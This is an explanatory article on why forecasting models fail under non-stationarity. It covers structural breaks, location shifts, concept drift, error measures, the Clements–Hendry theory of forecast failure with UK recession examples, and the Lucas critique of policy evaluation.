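# Non-stationarity in time series forecasting: why models trained on the past fail when conditions change

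## What does a forecasting model assume about the past and the future?

A time series is a set of measurements in time order, such as a country's monthly inflation rate, the number of vehicles passing a road sensor every five minutes, or a hospital's daily admissions. It is non-stationary if its statistical properties, such as its mean, its variance or its dependence on its own past, change over time. Forecasters usually fit a model to a series' past values and run it forward, which works only as long as the patterns in those values continue. When those patterns stop, the result can be forecast failure, meaning errors significantly larger than users expected from the model's past record. Economists and statisticians study the problem mostly under the name of structural breaks, and machine-learning researchers have a partly separate literature with its own terms.

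The forecast origin is the date of the last observation the forecaster has, and the horizon is the time from the origin to the date being forecast. If an economist uses data up to March to forecast September, the origin is March and the horizon is six months. Forecasters judge a model by comparing it with a baseline forecast, which follows a simple rule. The most common baseline is the naive forecast, which assumes that the next value will equal the last one. For a series with a strong yearly pattern, the usual baseline is the value from the same season a year earlier.

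### The first-order autoregression

An autoregression predicts a series from its own past. The first-order kind uses only the previous value:

y(t) = m(1 − r) + r × y(t − 1) + noise

Here y(t) is the value at time t, m is the long-run mean and r is the persistence. The noise is a random shock with an average of zero and a constant variance, and shocks in different periods are unrelated. *Non-Stationarity in the Embedding Space of Time Series Foundation Models* (Choi, Shook and Dubrawski, 2026) writes the same equation in a form that makes r easier to interpret: y(t) = m + r × (y(t − 1) − m) + noise. The fraction r of last period's gap between the series and its mean carries over into this period.

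With m = 2 and r = 0.5, the equation becomes y(t) = 1 + 0.5 × y(t − 1) + noise. If the latest value is 4, the forecast for the next period is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, and the forecasts after that are 2.5 and 2.25. At horizon h the forecast is 2 + 0.5^h × (4 − 2), which is 2.002 by the tenth period. By then the latest value has almost no influence, and the forecast is essentially the model's estimate of m.

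A forecaster who uses this equation estimates m, r and the noise variance from a stretch of past data called the estimation window. The forecast assumes that all three keep their values up to the horizon.

### Stationarity

A series is stationary, according to OTexts' *ARIMA models*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, if its statistical properties do not depend on the time at which someone observes it. The version that econometricians mostly use is weak stationarity, for which *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics* (2026) gives three conditions:

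- The mean is constant: E[y(t)] = m for every t.
- The covariance between two values depends only on the gap k between them and not on the date: Cov[y(t), y(t + k)] = g(k).
- The variance is finite. (Setting k = 0 in the second condition shows that it is also constant.)

Strong stationarity requires the joint distribution of any n consecutive values to stay the same when the window shifts s steps along the series, so that F[y(t + 1), …, y(t + n)] = F[y(t + s + 1), …, y(t + s + n)] for every s. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022), a tutorial on testing forecasts, adopts this stricter definition. Under it, a series whose distribution changes from symmetric to skewed is non-stationary even if its mean and covariances stay the same.

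The autoregression above meets the weak conditions. Repeatedly replacing each past value with its own equation gives y(t) as m plus the current shock, plus r times the previous shock, plus r² times the one before that, and so on. If r lies between −1 and 1, these weights shrink towards zero and old shocks fade. If the noise has variance v, the series has variance v(1 + r² + r⁴ + …) = v/(1 − r²), which is 1.33v for r = 0.5 and does not depend on the date t.

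A stationary series can still swing widely. The textbook plots nine series and classifies only two as stationary. One is the daily change in Google's share price during 2015. The other is the yearly number of Canadian lynx furs traded by the Hudson Bay Company, which rises and falls enormously as the lynx outgrow their food supply and die back. These cycles have no fixed length, so nobody can say in advance which years will be peaks. Quarterly beer production in Australia is not stationary because its expected level depends on the time of year.

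Many series that people want to forecast are therefore non-stationary, and the standard methods allow for this. Duke University's *Stationarity and differencing* notes that most of them assume mathematical transformations can make a series approximately stationary. So they usually assume only that some feature of the series will look the same in the future, whether that is its level, its period-to-period changes, or its departures from a trend line.

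### How a series can fail to be stationary

With a deterministic trend, the mean moves along a fixed path, such as a straight line a + b × t. The series returns to this path after each shock. A forecaster can estimate the path, subtract it and model what remains.

A unit root is the case r = 1. The term m(1 − r) becomes zero, so the mean drops out of the equation and leaves the random walk, y(t) = y(t − 1) + noise. Every past shock keeps its full weight for ever, and the variance after t periods is t × v, which grows without limit. Random walks often show long apparent trends that have no significance and reverse without warning. The best possible forecast of a random walk is the last observed value, so this naive forecast is hard to beat on series that come close to a random walk, such as share prices and wind speeds. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* warns that no one can meaningfully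 assess a complex model on such data without comparing it to the naive forecast.

Differencing removes a unit root by modelling the change y(t) − y(t − 1) instead of the level. For a random walk, the change is the noise, which is stationary. OTexts applies this to Google's 2015 share price, using the KPSS test, whose null hypothesis is that a series is stationary. The test rejects stationarity for the price (test statistic 3.56, p-value 0.01 or less) but not for the daily changes (test statistic 0.0989, p-value at least 0.1).

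In theory, a series changes behaviour abruptly at r = 1, but in data the change looks gradual. Choi and colleagues simulated windows of 128 values with increasing persistence. At r = 0.6 the series stayed near its mean, at 0.9 it moved more slowly, at 1 it wandered and at 1.1 it diverged. They then gave such windows to Chronos-2, a pretrained forecaster (a model trained once on many series and applied to new ones without further training). Its internal representation of the data changed smoothly as r rose, with no jump at 1.

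A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates the data, at one date or over a short period. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, write it as a regression:

y(t) = x(t)β + z(t)δ(j) + u(t)

The variables in x keep the same coefficients β throughout, while those in z have coefficients δ(j) that take a new value in each regime j. The error is u(t). A regime is a stretch of time, or a condition, in which the series behaves consistently, and each break starts a new regime. The analyst has to estimate the unknown break dates along with the coefficients.

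A location shift is a structural break that changes the long-run mean to which a series, or a relation between series, returns. In the autoregression it is a change in m, for example from 2 to 4. If r rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and m stays at 2, there is a break but no location shift. A location shift can occur even when the constant term in the equation stays the same. In y(t) = 1 + 0.5 × y(t − 1) + noise, the long-run mean is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. If the coefficient rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and the constant remains 1, the mean becomes 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4.

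Differencing helps much less with a break than with a unit root. Suppose that the noise is negligible and the autoregression has settled at its mean, so that the series runs 2, 2, 2. Then the mean m jumps to 4. The equation becomes y(t) = 2 + 0.5 × y(t − 1), and the next values are 3, 3.5 and 3.75. Every difference before the jump was zero, so the best forecast from the past data was no change, and it missed by 1. In a random walk, the rule that links one value to the next never changes, so past differences are a fair sample of future ones. A break changes the rule, and the earlier values, differenced or not, contain no information about when it will happen or how large it will be. Differencing does help afterwards. Because the forecast starts from the latest value, the next two errors shrink to 0.5 and 0.25, while forecasts from the old equation, with its mean still at 2, are still off by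 1.

Some series switch between regimes that recur, as road traffic does between free flow and congestion. Data from a regime become useful again each time it returns. If the switches follow fixed probabilities, the series as a whole can be stationary, like the lynx series, but to a forecaster with only a few weeks of data from one regime, the next switch will look like a break.

In gradual drift, m or another parameter instead moves slowly from one value to another, with no single break date. *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (2026) compares abrupt and gradual change in simulated series of 3,000 observations. In its abrupt scenario, the constant term jumps from 0 to 4 and the standard deviation of the noise jumps from 1 to 1.8, both at the 65% mark. In its gradual scenario, the constant follows one slow sine wave between 2 and −2 while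 the standard deviation rises steadily from 0.7 to 1.7. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) calls this smooth movement "incremental" and uses "gradual" for a transition in which the old and new processes operate side by side.

### The machine-learning terms

Machine-learning researchers describe the same events in terms of a model's inputs, X, and the outcome it predicts, Y. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on, and researchers call it drift when it develops over time. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, P(X), changes, but the distribution of the outcome for given inputs, P(Y | X), does not. In concept shift, which most authors call concept drift, P(Y | X) changes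 and P(X) does not.

In a time series, X can be the previous value and Y the next. A random walk then produces continual covariate shift, because its values keep moving into ranges not seen in training while the rule "last value plus noise" still holds. A location shift changes the rule, which is concept drift. When m moves from 2 to 4, an input of 2 is followed on average by 3 instead of 2. The inputs soon change as well, since the series now varies around 4, so the definition of concept drift that keeps P(X) fixed does not fit. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) handles such mixtures by defining covariate drift as any change in P(X), and "pure covariate drift" as a change in P(X) that leaves the relation to the outcome the same.

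The two vocabularies match only loosely. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* finds considerable overlap between a structural break and *sudden* concept drift, though a break only in the noise variance would not fit well with the usual idea of concept drift as a changed relationship. *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (2025) defines concept drift as a change in the correlation between the target series and external series. It calls a change in the mean, variance or autocorrelation of a single series a "temporal shift", so a location shift in one series is not concept drift under its definition.

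### Measuring the errors

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the forecast errors, ignoring their sign. *Error measures*, a textbook chapter, gives an example in which demand is 8 and forecasts of 10 and 6 both have an absolute error of 2. With a third forecast of 9, the MAE is (2 + 2 + 1)/3 = 1.67. The average of the signed errors would be 0.33, because the errors of +2 and −2 cancel.

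Often a forecaster wants a quantile of the outcome and not a single best guess. The 0.9 quantile is the value that the outcome will stay below with probability 0.9. The score for a quantile forecast is the pinball loss. For a forecast f of the quantile at level q, and an outcome y, it is:

q × (y − f) if y is at least f, and (1 − q) × (f − y) otherwise

If q = 0.9 and the forecast f is 10, an outcome of 12 gives a loss of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and an outcome of 8 gives a loss of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The loss therefore penalises a forecast that was too low nine times as heavily as one that was too high by the same amount. The true quantile gives the lowest expected loss, as *Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity* (2026) points out. Raising f slightly reduces the loss by q per unit when the outcome is above f and increases it by 1 − q per unit when the outcome is below. The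 expected reduction and increase balance when the probability of an outcome below f equals q. At q = 0.5 the pinball loss is half the absolute error. Some papers, including *Forecasting intermittent time series with Gaussian Processes and Tweedie likelihood* (2025), double the formula to remove the half, so scores from different papers may differ by a factor of two.

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. Two quantiles can serve as its endpoints. *Convolution Smoothed Quantile Regression for XGBoost* (2026) builds 90% intervals from the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles. In the autoregression with a latest value of 4, the forecast for the next period is 3. If the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the 90% interval runs from about 1.36 to 4.64. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. If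 17 of 20 such intervals contain the outcome, coverage is 85%, against a nominal 90%. Coverage does not account for width, so extremely wide intervals would score 100%.

Intervals computed this way assume that the fitted model is correct. The range from 1.36 to 4.64 allows for the noise, but not for errors in the estimates of m and r or for changes in their true values. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, observed that intervals tend to be too narrow, because forecasts of new data are often less accurate than the model's fit to the old data suggests.

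## Why do shifts in the mean cause repeated forecast errors?

A forecast can go wrong because the model leaves out a variable, its coefficients are inaccurate, the latest data are faulty or the economy has changed. The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry, later joined by Jennifer Castle, developed a theory that ranks these causes. They mainly argue that a wrong model rarely causes forecast failure by itself, and that the usual cause is a location shift, meaning a shift in the mean.

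The older textbook theory assumes that the model represents the economy well and that the economy's structure stays roughly the same up to the forecast horizon. If both assumptions hold, the model that best fits the past also gives the best forecasts. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, make the weaker assumptions that models are simplifications with many faults and that economies evolve and occasionally shift abruptly.

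### Wrong models in an unchanged world

In the same first-order autoregression, with long-run mean m = 2, persistence r = 0.5 and noise variance v, a forecaster who overlooks the link between one value and the next might forecast 2 every time. The errors then have a variance of 1.33v, compared with v for one-step forecasts from the correct equation. But they average zero and were just as large in the estimation window, so users had reason to expect errors of this size, and there is no forecast failure.

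Castle and colleagues show that omitting any number of relevant predictors from a regression makes its forecasts less precise but does not bias them, provided the data are stationary. In that case, each predictor moves the outcome through its departures from its own mean, and these departures average zero.

Even without a shift in the mean, forecasts are biased if the model omits a constant term that the series needs. Omitting a needed trend also biases the forecasts, and the errors grow over time. If a wrong model's successive errors are positively correlated, the usual formulas can understate the standard errors, and a test may then signal a failure when nothing has changed.

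### A shift in the mean

Now give the forecaster the exact equation, and let the true mean move from 2 to 6 while the model keeps 2. The next value is 6 × 0.5 + 0.5 × y(t) + noise. The forecast is 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × y(t). The terms in y(t) cancel, which leaves:

error = (1 − r) × (6 − 2) + noise = 2 + noise

The average error therefore stays at 2, whatever the latest value, until the forecaster changes the model. The noise is zero in this table, which also includes the naive forecast for comparison.

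| Periods after the shift | Actual value | Model's forecast | Model's error | Naive forecast | Naive error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 5.75 | 3.75 | 2 | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5.875 | 3.875 | 2 | 5.75 | 0.125 |

After the series settles near 6, the model forecasts a fall to 4 every period, but the series does not fall. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the model's 90% intervals contain only about 36% of the outcomes.

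For a forecast h steps ahead, the average error is (1 − r^h) × 4, which is 2 at one step, 3 at two steps, 3.5 at three and 3.996 at ten. Forecasts further ahead depend more on the model's estimate of the mean, so their average error approaches the full size of the shift, 4.

### A change in persistence alone

Suppose instead that the mean stays at 2 and r rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If y is the value at the forecast origin, the error h steps ahead is (0.8^h − 0.5^h) × (y − 2) plus accumulated noise. When the forecast starts at the mean, y − 2 is zero and only the noise remains. The errors still average zero, but beyond one step ahead their variance is larger than before because shocks now fade more slowly. Ten steps ahead, the variance is 2.75v, about twice the 1.33v that the model implies.

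In *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, Clements and Hendry (2008) simulated two series, each of which depended on the previous values of both. In one experiment, they changed all the intercepts and dynamic coefficients by between 30 and 100 standard deviations of the noise, but chose the new values so that the long-run means stayed the same. The resulting plot is almost identical to the one with no change. In another experiment, they moved only the means, by three standard deviations, and the break is obvious in the plot.

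Castle and colleagues derive a similar result for regressions. They write that forecast errors still average zero when the predictors' slopes and means all change, as long as the outcome's mean does not. This holds only if the forecaster measures each predictor from its new mean. If the equation keeps the old means, each change in a predictor's mean, multiplied by that predictor's old slope, biases the forecast.

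### The taxonomy of forecast errors

Hendry (2008), in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, uses algebra to split the forecast error into its sources. The table applies his decomposition to the first-order autoregression. The mean and persistence after a break are m′ and r′, and k and q are the values the model would estimate for them with unlimited data from before the break. The measured value at the forecast origin minus the true value is d.

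| Source | Contribution to the error at horizon h | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Changed mean | (1 − r′^h) × (m′ − m) | Not zero |
| Changed persistence | (r′^h − r^h) × (y − m) | Zero |
| Wrong mean before the break | (1 − q^h) × (m − k) | Not zero, but estimation normally removes it |
| Wrong persistence before the break | (r^h − q^h) × (y − m) | Zero |
| Estimation error | Depends on the sample; shrinks as the estimation window grows | Close to zero |
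| Mismeasured origin | About −q^h × d | Zero if the measurement errors are random |
| Noise | Accumulated shocks | Zero |

In general, only the two mean terms bias the forecasts. The persistence terms average zero because they multiply y − m, the distance from the mean at the forecast origin, which is positive for some forecasts and negative for others. Almost all estimation methods make the errors in the estimation window average zero, which removes the term for a wrong mean before the break. The remaining bias comes from the change in the mean.

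Estimation error affects forecasts much less than a shift in the mean does. With 100 observations and a noise standard deviation of 1, the estimated mean of this series is typically wrong by about 0.2. This changes the one-step forecasts by about 0.1, compared with the error of 2 caused by the mean shift in the worked example.

A mismeasured forecast origin is harder to deal with. Economic data arrive late, and statistical agencies revise them. If the first estimate of the latest value is too high by 1, the one-step forecast is too high by 0.5. This error looks like a location shift until a revision removes it. Castle and colleagues note that nobody can tell a break from a measurement error with a single data point, yet the forecaster should follow the new value after a break and discount it after a measurement error.

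Hendry and Clements (2001), in *Economic Forecasting*, give a longer list of nine sources of forecast error, including changes in the variance of the shocks. They rank changes in constants and trends as the most damaging, followed by mistakes with equivalent effects, such as an omitted trend, a badly estimated trend, or some errors in the data at the forecast origin.

### Models that return to an old equilibrium

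On average, a series that follows the autoregression closes a fraction 1 − r of its gap from the mean in each period. Econometricians call a model with this property an equilibrium-correction model. In economics, the equilibrium is often a relation between several variables. For example, the ratio of savings to income tends to return to a typical level even though both grow.

After a location shift, such a model treats the new normal level as a temporary departure and forecasts a return to the old one. A larger shift pulls the forecast more strongly in the wrong direction. *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (Clements and Hendry, 2010) shows why the errors can be much larger than the values being forecast. These models usually forecast growth rates, which are small, but the equilibrium is a relation between levels, whose mean can be large.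 Even a partial correction towards the wrong level can therefore be many times larger than normal growth.

*Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, places many kinds of model in this class. They include vector autoregressions (VARs), which predict several series from the past values of all of them, and dynamic factor models, which summarise many series by a few common movements. They also include dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which central banks use and which derive the economy's behaviour from assumptions about how households and firms make choices. Most models of variance also belong to the class, so a lasting change in the volatility of a share price can cause the same kind of error.

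In 1984, for example, banks in the United Kingdom introduced accounts that paid interest and allowed withdrawal on demand. This made holding money much cheaper, and people wanted to hold more of it. Clements and Hendry (2008) examined a model that explained M1, a narrow measure of the money stock, using income, inflation and an interest rate. The model had been stable for almost a decade. Estimated on data from 1964 to mid-1985, it forecast steady falls in inflation-adjusted M1 during the fastest rise on record. Almost all the outcomes from mid-1985 to mid-1989 lay outside the 95% intervals for its one-step forecasts.

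The model left out the interest paid on M1 itself, which had been zero until 1984. A model that included it might not have had a break, because whether a break occurs depends on the model as well as the economy. At most horizons, multi-step forecasts of money growth were more accurate than one-step forecasts because they converged to the long-run growth rate, which the shift had not changed.

### Why naive rules do well after a break

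Clements and Hendry removed the bias from the M1 forecasts without re-estimating the model. They rewrote it in differences, so that it no longer contained the old equilibrium. The naive forecast, which repeats the latest observation, benefits in the same way. That observation comes from the current economy, so it already reflects the new mean, the new coefficients and any variable that the model omits, and the forecaster does not need to know what changed.

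The naive forecast adds noise because it copies the last observation's random shock along with its level. In the autoregression with r = 0.5, its squared one-step errors average 1.33v while the mean is constant, against v for the correct equation. After a mean shift of size D, once the series has settled, the old model's squared errors average v + (1 − r)² × D². The naive forecast therefore has the smaller average squared error if D exceeds the standard deviation of the series, for any r between 0 and 1. With r = 0.5 and v = 1, this threshold is 1.15. For the shift of 4 in the worked example, the old model's squared errors average 5, against 1.33 for the naive forecast.

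This advantage exists only for forecasts made after the break, and the extra noise builds up over long horizons. Hendry and Clements cite a study by Eitrheim, Husebø and Nymoen (1999) that compared simple rules with the econometric model of Norges Bank, Norway's central bank. The simple rules forecast better at horizons of up to four quarters, and the bank's model forecast better at twelve. When the researchers split the same twelve quarters into three shorter periods and made new forecasts at the start of each, a simple rule based on second differences did best. With more starting points, more of the forecasts begin after a break.

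Hendry and Clements attribute these wins to adaptability and not to simplicity. A straight-line trend is as simple as any rule, and it forecasts badly because it never adjusts. A controlled experiment in *SynForecast* (2026) supports this. It added a single level shift of three times the typical standard deviation to simulated monthly series, at various distances before the forecast origin, and compared three methods on the last 18 months:

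- The seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from a year earlier, suffered only if the shift fell within its last season.
- NHITS, a neural network that used only the latest 18 observations, was almost unaffected by earlier shifts and strongly affected by shifts inside that window.
- AutoETS, a form of exponential smoothing fitted to the whole history, paid only a small cost for any shift six or more months back.

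Even a method fitted to old data can recover quickly from a shift in the mean if it keeps updating its estimate of the current level. The error of 2 in the worked example persists because the autoregression's mean is fixed.

### Forecasts of the 2008 recession

In 2008, a column in *The Independent* reported that no forecaster yet expected British output to fall over 2009 as a whole, and estimated the Bank of England's central forecast for that year at about 0.2% growth. By November, the Bank's *Inflation Report* put the start of the recession in the second half of 2008 and projected further falls in output, followed by a gradual recovery. Output fell by about 6% in 2008–9, the largest fall since the Second World War.

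Castle and colleagues tested how well different methods would have performed once the recession was under way. They estimated each method on data from 1958 to 2007 and made one-step forecasts of annual GDP growth for each quarter from the start of 2008 to mid-2011. In a second test, they estimated models of the annual unemployment rate on data from 1865 to 2008 and forecast the rate for 2009 to 2014. The table gives the bias (the average of actual minus forecast) and the root mean squared error, or RMSE (the square root of the average squared error). All figures are in percentage points.

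| Method | GDP growth: bias | GDP growth: RMSE | Unemployment: bias | Unemployment: RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR | −1.21 | 2.04 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| VAR with terms for past breaks | −1.95 | 2.62 | −0.09 | 0.79 |
| Same VAR in differences, without those terms | −0.02 | 1.14 | −0.24 | 1.10 |
| Naive forecast (last value) | −0.11 | 1.61 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Last value plus last change | −0.03 | 1.16 | −0.30 | 1.05 |
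| Average of all methods | −0.44 | 1.16 | −0.16 | 1.00 |

The VAR's growth forecasts were too high by 1.21 points on average, which fits the theory. Differencing the VAR while keeping its coefficients removed nearly all the bias and cut the RMSE by 44%. Modelling the past breaks more carefully made the VAR worse. The most accurate method for annual growth was an autoregression with an intercept correction, which adds the last error to the next forecast. Its RMSE was 0.98, against 1.65 without the correction.

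The plain naive forecast did less well than a simple reading of the theory might suggest. It was almost unbiased, but its RMSE of 1.61 was barely below the uncorrected autoregression's. The best forecasts came from econometric models that the researchers had made adaptive. The test's timing favoured adaptive methods, since it began just as the economy turned. The test also used GDP figures published in July 2011, while a forecaster in 2008 had only early estimates.

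Forecasts made with the data available at the time deteriorated in a similar way. Boneva, Fawcett and colleagues compared a large DSGE model with statistical and judgmental forecasts from 2000 to 2013 in *Forecasting the UK economy*. All of them became much less accurate after the financial crisis, and the decline was clearest in the DSGE model's GDP forecasts. Adding survey data on expectations improved those forecasts.

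Simple methods can also win for reasons other than breaks. In a comparison from calmer years, *A Real Time Evaluation of Bank of England Forecasts* (Groen, Kapetanios and Price, 2009) found that models using only past GDP growth generally beat the Bank's own growth forecasts, but the Bank's inflation forecasts were clearly better than those of the simple models.

The unemployment results were the opposite. No method suffered forecast failure, and the VAR with terms for past breaks was the most accurate, while differencing and intercept corrections only added noise. With six annual forecasts, the differences between most methods are too small to rank them firmly. The absence of forecast failure is still striking, because a 2% fall in output in 1991–2 had raised unemployment from 7% to 10%, while the much larger fall in 2008–9 raised it only from 5.5% to 8%. A model that predicted unemployment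 from GDP growth alone forecast a large rise that did not happen.

The models in the table used the real interest rate minus the growth rate. Growth collapsed, but the Bank of England cut its interest rate to 0.5% and bought bonds to lower long-term rates. Castle and colleagues suggest that these two shifts roughly cancelled out, which they call co-breaking, and left mean unemployment at the level the models predicted. They add that these models forecast better than robust rules only because there was no location shift in 2009–14. In 1944–49, when unemployment did shift, the naive forecast and the rule that adds the last change did best.

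A weakness of this explanation is that it can fit both good and bad forecasts. Castle and colleagues base their inference that the shifts cancelled partly on the forecasts being good, but under the same theory, bad, one-sided forecasts would have been evidence of a location shift. Errors that keep the same sign mean, almost by definition, that the model's mean is wrong. The testable claim is that most forecast failures in practice are of this type, and a few episodes are not enough to settle it.

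### When other changes matter

Changes in slopes matter most for forecasts that start far from the mean. Suppose the series stands at 6, the mean is 2 and the slope r rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The forecast error averages 1.2 at one step and 1.56 at two, then fades to 0.43 at ten and 0.05 at twenty. The error from a mean shift instead grows with the horizon. A persistent series also stays on one side of its mean for several periods, so over a short stretch the errors from a slope change can share a sign and look like a mean shift. Recessions push many economic series far from their means, so slope changes during recessions do more harm to forecasts.

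The average error fades only if r stays below 1. If r rises from 0.5 to 1, the series becomes a random walk, and the average error in this example approaches 4. Hendry's result excludes this case.

Slopes also matter when a forecaster uses them directly. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) simulated two processes and used their persistence to correct a combination of forecasts. At the break, persistence fell from 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.2 and 0.1. A fixed correction cut the mean squared error by 27% over the full sample, but after the break it raised the error by 11%, and a continually re-estimated correction raised it by 21%. Leaving out the first 12 periods after the break reduced the damage but did not restore the gain, because too little persistence remained to exploit.

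*Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure* (2018) describes abrupt changes in slope, the coefficient that links a predictor to the outcome, as arguably the most common problem in practice. This largely fits with the focus on shifts in the mean, because a slope change usually moves the mean too if the constant term stays the same, and so counts as a location shift. In Clements and Hendry's simulation, the means stayed fixed only because they chose new intercepts to offset the new slopes, and nothing ensures that this happens in a real economy.

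Forecasts can get worse even when every coefficient stays constant, because the relationship between predictors can change. If two predictors have always moved together, their separate effects are hard to estimate, but the forecasts are good as long as the predictors continue to move together. When they separate, the poorly estimated coefficients produce larger forecast errors. Hendry gives an example with 100 observations in which the variance of one combination of predictors rises from 0.001 to 0.1, and this alone doubles the variance of the forecast error. The problem disappears as new data allow better estimates.

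A rise in the variance of the noise, v, also makes forecast errors unexpectedly large. If v doubles, the errors still average zero, but the average squared error doubles and the old 90% intervals contain only about 76% of outcomes. *Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory* (2024) notes that tests based on squared errors detect such a change. These tests do not show whether the forecasts have become biased or only less precise, which matters because re-estimating the mean does not reduce the noise.

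The theory of Clements, Hendry and Castle therefore best explains errors that repeat in one direction. But Hendry and Clements point out that the slope changes that do the least damage to forecasts can do the most damage to policy advice, because the slopes determine the predicted effect of a change in interest rates or taxes. Policy can also alter the slopes, as the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976.

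## Why do policy changes and market reactions break learned patterns?

The coefficients of an economic model summarise how people behaved during the period the data cover. People act partly on what they expect governments, central banks and traders to do, so a new policy can change their behaviour and therefore the coefficients. Forecasts can have the same effect in financial markets, because traders act on the patterns they find.

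### The Lucas critique

The econometric models of the early 1970s contained a Phillips curve, a relation in which higher inflation goes with higher output and lower unemployment. Simulations with these models implied that a government could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting permanently higher inflation. In 1976 Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, showed how such a curve could fit the data well and still mislead the government. With illustrative numbers, his argument runs like this:

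1. Each firm sees the price of its own product but not the general price level. When its price rises, it cannot tell whether demand for its product has grown or all prices are rising.
2. The firm raises output only as far as it thinks its own price has risen relative to others. Across all firms, output therefore exceeds its trend by s × (inflation − expected inflation), where s is a positive number.
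3. Under the old policy, inflation fluctuates around 2% and everyone expects 2%. If s = 0.5, output exceeds its trend by 0.5 × inflation − 1. An economist who fits this line to the data finds a stable relation.
4. The government raises average inflation to 6%. The fitted line forecasts that output will be 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 2% above trend every year.
5. People come to understand the new policy and expect 6%. The line becomes 0.5 × inflation − 3, and output returns on average to its trend.

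From then on, the old line forecasts 2 points too high every year, because the policy the economist was using it to evaluate has caused a location shift in the relation between output and inflation. The forecast is right only while people still expect 2%. Lucas observed that the models of his day had roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation then under way, but not the later shift in the curve.

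The slope also depends on policy. In Lucas's model, s = b × τ²/(σ² + τ²), where b measures how readily producers shift output between periods, τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general price level, and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If b, τ² and σ² all equal 1, s is 0.5. If erratic policy raises σ² to 4, s falls to 0.2, because firms now attribute most of any price rise to general inflation.

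Lucas accepted that the same models made good short-term forecasts, which he attributed to the forecasters' habits. They refitted the equations often, ignored data from before 1947, and applied intercept corrections based on the average of recent errors, in effect letting the coefficients drift. Such forecasts can be accurate a few quarters ahead and still contain no information about the effect of an untried policy.

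Some policies also change behaviour at once. If a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, people who know it will end keep up most of their spending. They immediately spend a much larger share of their after-tax income, so even short-term forecasts go wrong.

### Models of behaviour that policy does not change

Lucas's remedy was to separate the parts of behaviour that policy alters from the parts it does not. In the example, b depends on technology and tastes, and τ² on conditions in individual markets, so he expected neither to vary with policy. Expected inflation and σ² do vary with it. An economist who has estimated b and τ² can therefore calculate the slope and the constant under a policy rule that no government has yet adopted. Central banks' DSGE models follow this approach.

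Lucas limited the remedy to rules that the public knows and understands, because he thought no model could forecast the consequences of arbitrary, unannounced decisions. Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon objected that the remedy is itself open to the Lucas critique, since governments also make choices and people may anticipate a change of rule. Grossman answers this objection in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* by modelling the policymakers' choices as well. Keynesian economists tested whether behaviour had in fact shifted with policy, and questioned how much the critique explained the simultaneous rise in unemployment and inflation in the 1970s.

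Hendry and Mizon (2012), in *Forecasting from Structural Econometric Models*, argued that a correct structural model can still forecast badly. They simulated 50 observations of a series x that depends on its own last value and on an outside variable z:

x(t) = c + r × x(t − 1) + z(t) + noise

At observation 41, r is cut from 0.8 to 0.4, and five periods later it is restored to 0.8. The table gives the results for different values of the constant c and the mean of z.

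| Constant c | Mean of z | Forecasting model | Long-run mean of x | Forecasts after the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Correct before the break | Stays at 0 | Hardly affected |
| 10 | 0 | Correct before the break | Falls from 50 to 17 | Badly biased |
| 0 | 10 | Correct before the break, with future z known | Falls from 50 to 17 | Badly biased |
| 10, raised to 50 during the break | 10 | Leaves out z | Stays at 100 | No forecast failure |

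The third row matters most for policy. If z is a tax rate or an interest rate, that row describes a forecaster who had the right equation and knew the government's future decisions, and whose forecasts still failed. The other rows agree with Clements and Hendry's simulations, in which only a shift in the mean was obvious. After such a shift, differencing the model cut the root mean squared error over the last nine forecasts from 3.8 to 2.0, but raised it from 0.87 to 1.0 when nothing had changed.

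Another weakness of structural models is that most assume rational expectations, meaning that people expect the average outcome given all the information they have. Hendry (2017), in *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics*, points out that this average depends on the distribution from which the next outcome will come, while people know at best the current distribution. If inflation has averaged 2% and its mean unexpectedly jumps to 6% tomorrow, everyone who reasoned correctly from the evidence will be wrong by 4 points on average.

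These models also rely on the law of iterated expectations. Under this law, a person's best guess today of what she will expect tomorrow equals her best guess today of the outcome. But once she notices the jump tomorrow, she will expect about 6%, not 2%. DSGE models use the law to plan saving and investment over many years, so a shift in the mean undermines the plans as well as the forecasts. Hendry's example is the Bank of England's DSGE model BEQEM, which broke down in the financial crisis. The Bank replaced it with another DSGE model, COMPASS. When researchers later ran COMPASS over the same recession, it forecast rising growth while output was falling sharply.

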